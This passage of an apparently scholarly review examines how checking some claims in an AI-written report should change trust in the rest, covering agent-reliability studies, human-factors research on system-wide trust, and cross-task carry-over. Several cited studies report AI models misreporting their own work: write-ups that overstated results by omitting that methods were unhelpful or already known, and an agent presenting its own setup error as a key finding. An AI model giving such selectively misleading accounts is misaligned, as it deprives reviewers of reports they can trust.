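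The fact that an agent finished its work can be even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 agent runs across 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every run but solved only 44% of the tasks, so submission couldn't help anyone tell that model's good work from its bad.

### Research and analysis

AI agents can do competent technical work in research and still draw poor conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional funds for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and provided code to reproduce their results. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents'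 papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The papers received 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, but 2 and 1 for quality, which covered the choice of experiments and whether the conclusions followed. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Rerunning those experiments might have confirmed every number without revealing this problem. Two papers are too few to show how common the pattern is, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

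The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap between technical results and the account of them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch excluded improvements from outside the task's scope and adjusted for slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

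Both write-ups overstated these results. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both also described their methods in detail while barely acknowledging earlier work. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A spot check of individual claims can easily miss this, because every claim can be accurate while an omission makes the whole report misleading.

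The same problem appears in more routine analysis. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on Epoch's own work by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who checked the 22% figure would have found it correct, but the conclusion Astra drew from it was wrong.

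### Stronger models are better at most things

Different qualities also appear to improve together. In METR's 2026 study, newer models generally scored higher on the tests and had more of their code accepted by maintainers. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality, and the next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, though METR considers the evidence for that difference weak. GPT-5 was an exception, with substantially worse code quality than the Anthropic models.

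In Epoch's results, too, general ability did not bring every part of the work up to standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

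Different models may also have the same weak points. *CogGym* (2026) compares the judgments of AI models with those of people in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or poorly on the same experiments, which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the task. If AI reports follow the same pattern, a reviewer who switches to another leading model may find that the same kinds of claim are still unreliable.

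A correlation across models is useful to a reviewer mainly when she doesn't know how good her model is. Suppose a strong model gets 95% of figures and 90% of conclusions right, while a weak one gets 80% and 60% right. If she thinks either is equally likely to have written her report, she should start with 75% confidence in each conclusion. If she then checks five figures and finds them all correct, the strong model is more likely to have written the report, and she should raise her confidence to 81%. But if she already knows that the strong model wrote it, correct figures should raise her confidence in the conclusions only if that model's reports with more accurate figures also tend to have more accurate conclusions. She can't learn whether they do from METR's comparison of models.

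### Asking the same question again

A model that answers a question correctly once may still get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

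Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success would all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built them from prompts that at least one model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A reviewer who has verified facts that the model took from text therefore has little evidence about numbers that it read from a chart.

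Inconsistency also matters when a model revises its work. If the reviewer verifies 5 claims and then asks for a shorter report, the model may reword them. Even if each rewording had only a 3% chance of introducing an error, there would be a 14% chance that at least one claim was wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* used separate questions, so it doesn't show how often revision introduces such errors.

### Figures and conclusions remain unmeasured

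None of these studies estimates r for the figures and conclusions in AI reports. To estimate it, researchers would need many reports from one model, with separate error rates for the figures and the conclusions in each. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and METR studied code. *Lost in Stories* correlates different types of error across AI outputs, but they are all inconsistencies in fiction. The studies also don't show whether accurate citations predict sound interpretation of the sources, or whether clear writing predicts accurate content.

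For the market report, r values of 0.2 and 0.5 are therefore both defensible. With either value, finding 5 correct figures justifies only slightly more confidence in the conclusions.

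## Does one faulty component lower trust in the sound ones?

If the reviewer of the market report opens her first source and finds that the sales figure is wrong, she has to decide how much to doubt the other 39 claims. Human-factors researchers have studied a version of this problem since the early 1990s, using systems with several automated parts, one of which fails. Some of their experiments resemble the ideal design described earlier, because they vary what people learn about one part and then measure trust in the others. But the parts are separate devices, and participants nearly always learn that the first one is faulty.

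### One unit or several

*System-wide trust* means treating several automated aids as one unit, so that a failure in one lowers trust in all. *Component-specific trust* means judging each aid on its own record. Keller and Rice compared the two in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could follow or ignore its advice. They trusted a perfect aid less when the other was unreliable, which researchers call the *pull-down effect*.

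If operators treat their aids as one unit, they should overrate the faulty aid as well as underrate the sound ones. An operator who judges a perfect aid and a 75% reliable one by their average will think each is 87.5% reliable. She underrates the perfect aid by 12.5 percentage points and overrates the faulty one by as much. With seven perfect aids and one that is 70% reliable, the average is about 96%, so she underrates each perfect aid by about 4 points and overrates the faulty one by about 26. Researchers have concentrated on the underrating of sound aids, although overrating a faulty one could be more dangerous.

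### Gauges and drones

Keller and Rice had a small sample from one university, and their unreliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, with one faulty aid and three perfect ones, and gave participants no other task. Their faulty aid missed real problems, whereas Keller and Rice's gave false alarms. The faulty aid still lowered trust in the perfect ones. According to Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, this happened even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved participants' performance, but how often they agreed with each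 aid still largely reflected system-wide trust.

These two experiments are the best evidence that people generalize too far from a failure, because someone who knows that an aid is perfect has no reason to trust it less when the aid beside it fails. Participants may not have fully believed what the researchers told them, but the feedback should have helped convince them.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, each with an aid that reported faults. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The experiment measured compliance, which means acting when an aid reports a fault, and reliance, which here has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject: leaving a gauge alone while its aid is silent. The faulty aid lowered both compliance with and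 reliance on the perfect aids, whether it raised false alarms or missed faults, but false alarms had the larger effect.

One likely reason is that false alarms are easier to notice, since the operator looks at the gauge and sees that nothing is wrong. If the same holds for text, a false sales figure would lower trust in the market report more than a missing licensing rule would, even if the omission were better evidence of careless work.

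The newest evidence is Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability. In its review of earlier experiments, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that this spread of distrust can slow people's responses, worsen their performance and lead them to spend more time verifying aids that work.

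### Passengers who know nothing about the other devices

The operators in the gauge experiments could watch every aid work. Winter and colleagues instead asked 98 people in Europe to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants rated their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screens on a scale from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure rated the five devices lower on average. The partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation the failure accounts for, was 0.09, or a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

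Rice and colleagues repeated the study with 94 Americans and found a much larger effect, of about 1.5 standard deviations (partial eta squared 0.37). They then asked another 120 Americans to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Average trust across the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than in a group that read about no fault (partial eta squared 0.33). These averages include the device that failed, so they probably overstate how far distrust spread to the others.

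People who said they felt more negative when automation fails also reported less trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in trust in the flight study and 18% in the car study. Rice and colleagues suggest that much of the spread of distrust may be emotional. But they calculated each person's loss of trust by comparing that person's rating with the other group's average, so the same correlation would appear if these people had distrusted the devices all along.

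These studies can't show that the passengers lost too much trust. The same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one could be weak evidence of poor maintenance in general. Winter and colleagues call the passengers' reaction somewhat illogical because the devices are independent, but the passengers didn't know that. The studies are still closer than the gauge experiments to the reviewer's situation, because she, like the passengers, learns about one part and has no record of how the others perform.

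### The apparent boundary of a system

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people judge parts more separately when each has its own identity. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different voice for each room. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials. Over the next 48 trials, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time while the others kept working perfectly. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

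| | One voice, before the faults | One voice, after | Four voices, before the faults | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Living-room tasks automated | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Tasks automated in the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, students lost trust in the living room, but the small drop for the other rooms was not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms also changed, rising by 19 points. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust because ratings for all the rooms changed when one failed. But a rise is the opposite of the pull-down effect, and it looks more like contrast, with the three perfect rooms seeming better beside the faulty one.

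They also consider whether students were simply correcting early ratings that had been too low. Students had automated only about a third of the first 12 tasks, so those ratings rested on about four successes per room. But the students with four voices also saw more successes later and did not raise their ratings. No group used a fully reliable house throughout, so the experiment can't show how trust would have changed without the fault. The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how often students used the automation, although average use followed much the same pattern as trust.

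Older experiments also suggest that distrust tends to stay within the faulty component. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurizing plant with three subsystems. Those who lost trust in a faulty subsystem kept trusting the other two. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that distrust spread between functions of the same component, but not to independent components. The claims in an AI report seem more like functions of one component, since one model writes them all in the same voice. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure but could not confirm the original account of how trust develops, in which faith comes first. That is reason for some caution about the 1996 results, though it doesn't bear directly on the spread of distrust.

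Making components look different may not be enough to get people to trust each one separately. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people worked with four drones that either looked alike or differed in color, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both cases. Participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of each as another drone. Similarly, giving each chapter of an AI report its own layout might do little to make readers judge the chapters separately.

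### Fighter pilots

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found no pull-down effect, in which one faulty component lowers trust in the sound ones, among thirteen experienced US fighter pilots, some of them retired. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone fell behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the problem within 20 seconds, a controller described it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike a target, then rated the drones. Dolan (2024) summarizes the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, and Mator and Piper describe the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

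A faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this had no significant effect either.

Expertise could explain the result, since pilots know that a fault in one aircraft is seldom evidence of a fault in another. Lee and Moray's participants, who also judged components separately, had several days of practice. But Lopez and colleagues cite a study that found a pull-down effect among military cadets, so if expertise is the explanation, people may need more of it than cadets have.

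It is harder to tell whether the simulator's realism mattered, because the faults were also milder. The drone fell behind once and recovered, whereas the unreliable aids in most of the other experiments were wrong 25% to 40% of the time. The pilots therefore had less reason to distrust even the faulty drone, and less distrust that could spread to the sound components.

Workload seems a weaker explanation. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure, or with several tasks, may have to trust or distrust a system as a whole. But the pilots were busy and still judged the drones separately, and Rice and Geels found a pull-down effect in people who had only one task.

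The most serious limitation is the small sample of 13 people. When each person is compared with themselves, a standard test on a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect is at least 0.85 times its standard deviation across people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need replication with other samples and in other domains. Testing students in the same simulator, or pilots on the eight gauges, would help separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the other differences.

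### Does success spread too?

For spot checks, it matters more whether a part that works raises trust in the others. To test this, researchers would need to keep a faulty aid the same and vary the quality of the aids around it. If working aids raise trust in the others, people should trust the faulty aid more when the rest are perfect. Most of these experiments instead vary the faulty aid and measure trust in the perfect ones. In the smart-home experiment, trust in the living room fell by more than 20 points in both groups even though the other three rooms worked perfectly, but no group had four faulty rooms for comparison.

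Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, provides more direct evidence. Participants in a simulated search-and-rescue task worked with two aids of different reliability. They adjusted their trust to each aid's actual reliability, but their view of one aid also affected their view of the other. The size and even the direction of this bias depended on whether they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. In one result, which Lopez and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own, a reliable aid seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one. The same kind of contrast could make a mediocre component look worse beside a good one, so one component's success does not necessarily raise trust in the others.

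Research on broader attitudes to AI has also mostly tested the effects of negative information. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, which found that people generalize more broadly from the failures of government AI systems than from human failures. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites a similar "one bad apple" effect across unrelated algorithms.

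In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software at work or followed normal procedure. Reading about the misconduct worsened people's moral judgments of other assistants, whether the wrongdoer was a chatbot or a person. In a second experiment, which gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general, the effect persisted only for AIs. Neither experiment tested unusually good behavior, but the paper cites evidence that helpful contact with one member of another social group can improve people's opinion of the whole group, so the effect of good conduct may also spread in some settings.

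Trust can reasonably fall quickly after an error and recover slowly, because an error is more informative than a correct result when errors are rare. The reviewer whose beliefs about the error rate follow Beta(1, 9) expects a rate of 10%. One correct claim lowers the expected rate for the others to 9.1%, but one false claim raises it to 18.2%. She would then need nine more correct claims to bring it back to 10%.

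AI systems that check each other's work can show the same pattern. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), four agents played a series of games in which each knew one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check another part, and one that submitted a wrong password died. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. Over several games with a reliable teammate, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than versions with no memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate failed in the first game, most of these models still reduced their checking afterwards, but more slowly.

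Counting successes and failures could produce that slow recovery, but it can't easily explain why two consecutive failures lowered the Claude models' trust in the teammate for much longer than two failures spread apart did. The evidence comes from only 5 to 10 runs per condition.

### What one error in a report justifies

Separate aids are an imperfect model of the claims in one report, mainly because an error should affect trust differently. In the gauge experiments, the perfect aids stayed perfect whatever the faulty one did, so any loss of trust in them was a mistake. But one AI model wrote all 40 claims in the market report, so a false claim should lower trust in the others somewhat. If the average error rate is 10% and errors cluster as measured in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a false claim raises the chance that the next one is false to between 12% and 24%.

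Suppose the reviewer checks 5 random claims and finds one false. Under a Beta(1, 9) prior, the chance that any one of the other 35 is false rises from 10% to 13.3%, and the chance that they are all correct falls from 20% to 8%. She should trust each remaining claim only a little less, but be fairly sure that the report contains more errors. She would lose about 30 correct claims if she threw the report away, but would probably approve several more errors if she corrected only the one she found and signed.

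If errors are independent and occur at a known rate, finding one would leave her view of the rest unchanged, just as a pass would. But if she knows that the report contains exactly 2 errors, finding one of them in 5 checks should make her trust the other 35 claims more, because their error rate falls from 5% to 2.9%.

The reviewer also has less to learn from than an operator does. An operator can watch the aid on one gauge succeed dozens of times while the aid on the next gauge fails, and so learn which is more reliable. A claim is right or wrong only once, so it has no such record. To decide which other claims to doubt, the reviewer has to work out what caused the error. If the model misread a table, she should first recheck the other figures from that table. If it invented a source, she should open all the other citations before spending more time on the arithmetic.

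Sometimes a reviewer won't know which part is at fault. A projected market size may look impossible even though each of the six figures behind it seems plausible. Chen's agents had a similar problem, since they never saw a teammate's wrong answer and had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% for the version without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 still directed about a quarter of its checks there, as it would if it checked all four parts equally, but this rose to more than half after two consecutive failures. Checking everything after one unexplained failure can be a sensible way to find the cause, so a reviewer who rechecks all six figures has not necessarily lost too much trust in the five that turn out to be correct.

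## Do people carry their belief in an AI from one task to the next?

The experiments with several devices mostly tested how one device's failure affects trust in the others. Other researchers' experiments are closer to the market report case, because a single AI did several tasks and people saw it succeed as well as fail.

### Three tasks with one assistant

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Its 240 participants worked with one assistant on three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel, and 90% on pictures. An accuracy of 30% is unrealistic for a current model, and worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but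 it made the assistant's performance clearly different from task to task.

Each task had 10 trials, for 7,200 in all. Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right. On each trial they either answered the question themselves or delegated it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave a new estimate. The researchers could therefore compare each person's belief at the end of one task with their belief at the start of the next.

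Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. They may have learned something about the assistant and applied it to the new task, or some people may trust AI more than others and give higher numbers throughout. Further analyses in the paper's appendix help separate these two explanations.

| Comparison | Difference in belief at the start of the next task |
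|---|---|
| Belief 10 points higher after the previous task, main analysis | 3.0 points |
| The same, simpler regression | 4.3 points |
| The same, comparing each person only with herself | 0.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy 10 points higher in the previous task | 0.9 points |

When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over nearly disappeared. That estimate is probably too low. Each person supplied only two comparisons, and someone who began the second task with an unusually high belief would also tend to finish it with one, which pushes this kind of estimate down. The last row is the best evidence that experience matters, because task order was random. People were about 5 points more optimistic about the next task when the assistant had been right 90% of the time instead of 30%. This fits the main estimate if participants'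 beliefs moved only about 0.3 points for each point of accuracy.

Differences between people were larger. A participant who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with a belief about 8 points higher. *Bias in the Loop* tested how people review AI suggestions and also found that attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of how well reviewers did. Sceptical reviewers caught more errors, while the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference. A reader's prior opinion of AI may therefore affect her trust in the unchecked parts more than a spot check does.

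### Updating at half the Bayesian rate

Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers set a benchmark by asking each participant before a task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The researchers used these answers to estimate how firmly the participant held their initial belief, and expressed this as a number of imagined earlier observations, like the counts in a Beta distribution. Someone who starts at 60% with a weight of 9 observations should move to 64% after a correct answer, or to 54% after a wrong one.

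Participants changed their beliefs about half as much as this benchmark required, which psychologists call conservatism. The same person would typically have gone from 60% to 62% after a correct answer. The exact figure is uncertain because the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the belief changes. Noise in the hypothetical answers would also make people seem more conservative than they were. Looser analyses, which used up to 6,560 changes, gave nearly the same result.

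Conservatism would make the reviewer of the market report adjust her confidence too little, whether the claims she checks turn out right or wrong. After 5 correct claims, her confidence in each of the others would rise from 90% to only 91.7%, instead of the 93.3% that the Beta(1, 9) prior justifies.

Beliefs also predicted whether participants delegated. When a participant's belief in the assistant was 10 points higher, the odds that she delegated the next answer were about 20% higher. When her confidence in herself was 10 points higher and her belief in the assistant was the same, the odds were about 14% lower. By these estimates, the carry-over between tasks would change few decisions, because starting a task with a belief 3 or 4 points higher would raise an even chance of delegating to only 51% or 52%.

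### Choice independence

Other experiments found larger effects on delegation. They tested *choice independence*, the principle that an AI's performance on one task should not affect the decision to delegate an unrelated task to it. Someone who would delegate task A to an AI that does well at both A and B should also delegate A to an AI that does equally well at A but badly at B. The principle applies only if performance on B is no evidence of performance on A.

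Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people carry their belief in an AI from one task to the next. Their 611 participants played farmers and predicted how much water two invented crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind. The prediction was easy for one crop, because participants received a hint about which measurements mattered, and hard for the other. Participants could delegate the prediction for either crop to an AI. Before deciding whether to delegate, they studied the AI's errors on each crop over 20 simulated rounds and made 10 practice predictions with feedback.

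In the main comparison, the AI's predictions for the easy crop were as good as possible. They were off by about 3,000 gallons on average, while participants' own predictions were off by 8,000 to 9,000, so participants would have earned more by always delegating. The table shows how often they delegated the easy crop's prediction, depending on how well the AI predicted the hard crop.

| Random variation in the crops' needs | AI good at both crops | AI good at the easy crop only |
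|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Large but rare | 52% | 41% |

Errors on the hard crop therefore reduced delegation on another crop by about 11 percentage points, even though the AI's predictions for that crop were as good as before. But errors on the easy crop could make participants delegate the hard crop more often. This resembles the contrast in the smart-home experiment, where the working rooms seemed better beside a faulty one.

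The same research group then tested a more realistic task in *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025). Participants used an LLM to help them write two advertisements for a wildlife charity, one in English and one in Spanish, where language models are often weaker. Those who began in Spanish later used the assistant less in English, and there was moderate evidence that those who began in English used it more in Spanish. Neither fatigue nor practice explains this well, because either should have moved both groups in the same direction. The carry-over did not affect how much money readers of the advertisements gave.

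Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI's help. Participants adjusted their trust in the AI on the unfamiliar items according to how well it did on the familiar ones. People who spot-check an AI's output often do so in similar conditions, since they can verify the parts they understand but have to decide how much to trust the rest.

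### Expecting one general ability

People who think of an AI as having one general ability will naturally carry their belief in it from one task to the next. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people lean towards this view. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. For each topic, the researchers chose language models about as accurate as the people used for comparison.

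Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. But they expected its scores on different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even after seeing the results, when the true correlations were similar. When the AI did poorly in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had already been underestimating it on math and video games. Even in the last round, their estimates for the separate topics were too close to the AI's overall average.

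Participants also began with high expectations of the AI. Those who never saw the true scores thought the AI had answered 3 more questions correctly per set than they had, compared with 0.8 more for another person. Among those who saw the scores of a high-scoring AI or person, final estimates were still about 0.6 questions higher for the AI, though the two were about equally accurate.

The experiment took place in January 2023 with models that are now obsolete, and people have since had far more experience with AI. The AI was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers could use a different model for each topic. A single real model might have more closely related abilities, so it may have been reasonable for participants to expect this at the start, but they gave too little weight to the scores that followed.

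### Which results people generalize from

One answer is much weaker evidence than a set of 12, and people usually treat it that way. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how seeing an AI's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. The paper calls this the *human generalization function*. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

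For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change beliefs and used more of those in the survey. A wrong answer had a predicted 46% chance of changing what people believed about the other question, compared with 32% for a correct answer. Both figures may be too high for ordinary pairs because of how the researchers selected the examples, but the difference fits other evidence that errors affect trust more than successes do.

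Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 fitted expectations best if people used a model whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than wrong. If mistakes were so serious that people used a model only when they were at least 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 out of 1. Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392. A likely reason is that people see a stronger model succeed more often and so expect more of it, even on the questions it will get wrong.

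The difference between those scores is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it fails, and they gave all eight models a little over a 60% chance of getting those right. The models are also old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones, but it is more likely to remain true that a better model can mislead its users more. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably give it single-variable ones too, so more of the answers she uses could be wrong.

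People make this kind of mistake partly because they judge difficulty by human standards. A person who can solve a hard math problem can nearly always solve an easy one, but this is less true of AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school math problems to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). It solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how many people could solve each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems people find hard. They lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, but the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* also missed some questions that are easy for people.

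In a second experiment, 117 people chose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve a problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, whereas people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Participants generalized more when the AI seemed more human. When it had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, 34% ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a neutral "black box".

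Strange errors can also lower trust too much. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expecting parents wrong answers that a parenting chatbot had actually given, although most of its answers were useful. Some participants saw reasonable misunderstandings of the question, while others saw answers that were equally useless but further from what a person might have said. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49% of those who saw the reasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others.

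### When carry-over is sensible

Whether carry-over is a mistake depends on how an AI's abilities are related and on what people know about them. The benchmark in the three-task experiment was no carry-over. This would be right if participants knew that the tasks were unrelated, but they knew only that one assistant would help with all three. If accuracy across AI systems varies by the same amount on two tasks, and the correlation between accuracy on one and accuracy on the other is r, then a belief 10 points higher about the first task justifies a belief 10 × r points higher about the second. The observed carry-over of 3 to 4 points would be right if r were 0.3 to 0.4.

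The participants also had little other information about how accurate the assistant would be on a new task, so it was reasonable for them to use the previous task as a guide. After controlling for their belief at the end of the previous task, the researchers found that average starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, even though the assistant's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

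In this experiment, the AI's accuracy on one task was still a bad guide to its accuracy on the others. Each participant saw each accuracy level exactly once, so the average accuracy of the remaining tasks was 45% after the picture task and 75% after the grammar task. Anyone who knew the design should have expected less of the AI after it did well on a task. Similarly, a reader who knows that a report contains exactly 2 false claims should trust the remaining claims less after finding that the 5 she checked are true. This pattern is an artifact of the design. Real AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, although that is less useful to someone who already knows which model she is using.

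Carry-over is harder to defend once people have direct evidence about the new task. The farmers in Erlei and colleagues' experiment saw 30 rounds of the AI's predictions for the easy crop before they decided whether to delegate it. If a person's initial belief counts as much as 10 observations, it should have only a quarter of the total weight after 30 more, so a 10-point difference in initial belief should shrink to 2.5 points. Delegation fell by 11 points, but this does not prove that beliefs differed by more than 2.5 points, because a small change in belief can reverse a close decision. Still, this fall and the trivia experiment, where people also had direct evidence and used too little of it, are together the best evidence that people carry over more than they should.

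### From separate tasks to parts of one report

Taken literally, the estimates from the three-task experiment imply that checking figures would usually raise trust in conclusions too little. If the reviewer updates at half the Bayesian rate, finding 5 correct figures raises her confidence in the other figures by 1.7 points. If she carries 30% to 43% of that rise over to the conclusions, her confidence in them rises by 0.5 to 0.7 points. In the earlier example, where figures and conclusions have different error rates, the justified rise was 1.2 points for an r of 0.2 and 3 points for an r of 0.5. Her trust in the conclusions would rise too much only if r were below about 0.1.

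There are good reasons to doubt that the estimates apply directly to a single report. Each new task in the experiment began with a tutorial and a question about the assistant's accuracy, which reminded participants that the task was different. A report moves from figures to conclusions without such a break, and all of it reads as the work of one author, so readers may carry over much more than 43%. More carry-over is also justified, because the parts of a report share sources and depend on each other, unlike grammar and travel planning.

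The participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, whether or not they had delegated. Someone who began the grammar task with too much faith in the assistant soon saw it get most of the questions wrong. The reviewer doesn't get this feedback on the conclusions she never checks, so if finding the figures correct makes her too confident in the conclusions, she can stay that way until the company acts on the report.

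## What do readers infer about text that carries no mark?

A reviewer who checks part of a report often ticks the figures she has verified or flags the claims she doubts. Software can add such marks too. The next reader has to interpret the unmarked claims, which may have passed a check or never had one. She may not know how much of the report was checked.

### Warnings on false headlines

The best-known evidence comes from social media. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that fact-checkers had judged false. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting such warnings on some false headlines makes the other headlines, including false ones, seem more believable. They call this the *implied truth effect*.

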